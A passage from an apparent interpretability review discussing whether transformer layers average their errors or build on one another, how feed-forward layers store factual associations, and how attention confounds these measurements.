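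A layer's position may also matter. In Pythia-410M, the strongest connected components lay in a band below the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues also found the strongest dependence in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. It could therefore be mostly the lower layers that build on earlier results, while the upper ones average or refine. But Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers, so they would have missed an upper layer that depends on one much further down.

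### Consequences for stored associations

Even if layers mostly average out their errors, feed-forward layers could still retrieve associations from their weights. Several layers might each write a rough version of "Apple" at the last token of "Beats Music", and their sum would be less noisy than any one of them. This would fit the redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found for individual facts. But averaging would make the same content more reliable, and it gives no reason to expect that content to become richer or more abstract.

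Joint dependence fits a version of the accumulation account in which what one layer retrieves affects what a later layer retrieves. For example, one layer might recognise the Golden Gate Bridge from its separate words, and a later one might then add San Francisco. In the simplest version, each layer adds its own associations with the subject's name regardless of what the others have added, so layers should depend little on one another once the model has identified the subject. The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues describe would require a further change to the account, because some of the associations that one layer adds would disappear at the next.

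None of these studies isolates what feed-forward layers do in a trained language model. The measurements of angles and connected components use whole layers, which add attention and feed-forward updates together. The teacher-student networks contain only feed-forward layers, but their teachers have random weights and no facts to store. Peng and colleagues' model has no feed-forward layers.

The dependence between layers may come largely from attention. Zhang and colleagues saw joint processing more clearly once they included attention, and they doubt that attention and feed-forward updates contribute independently. A feed-forward layer may respond differently after an earlier layer has run only because attention has since brought in new information from another token.
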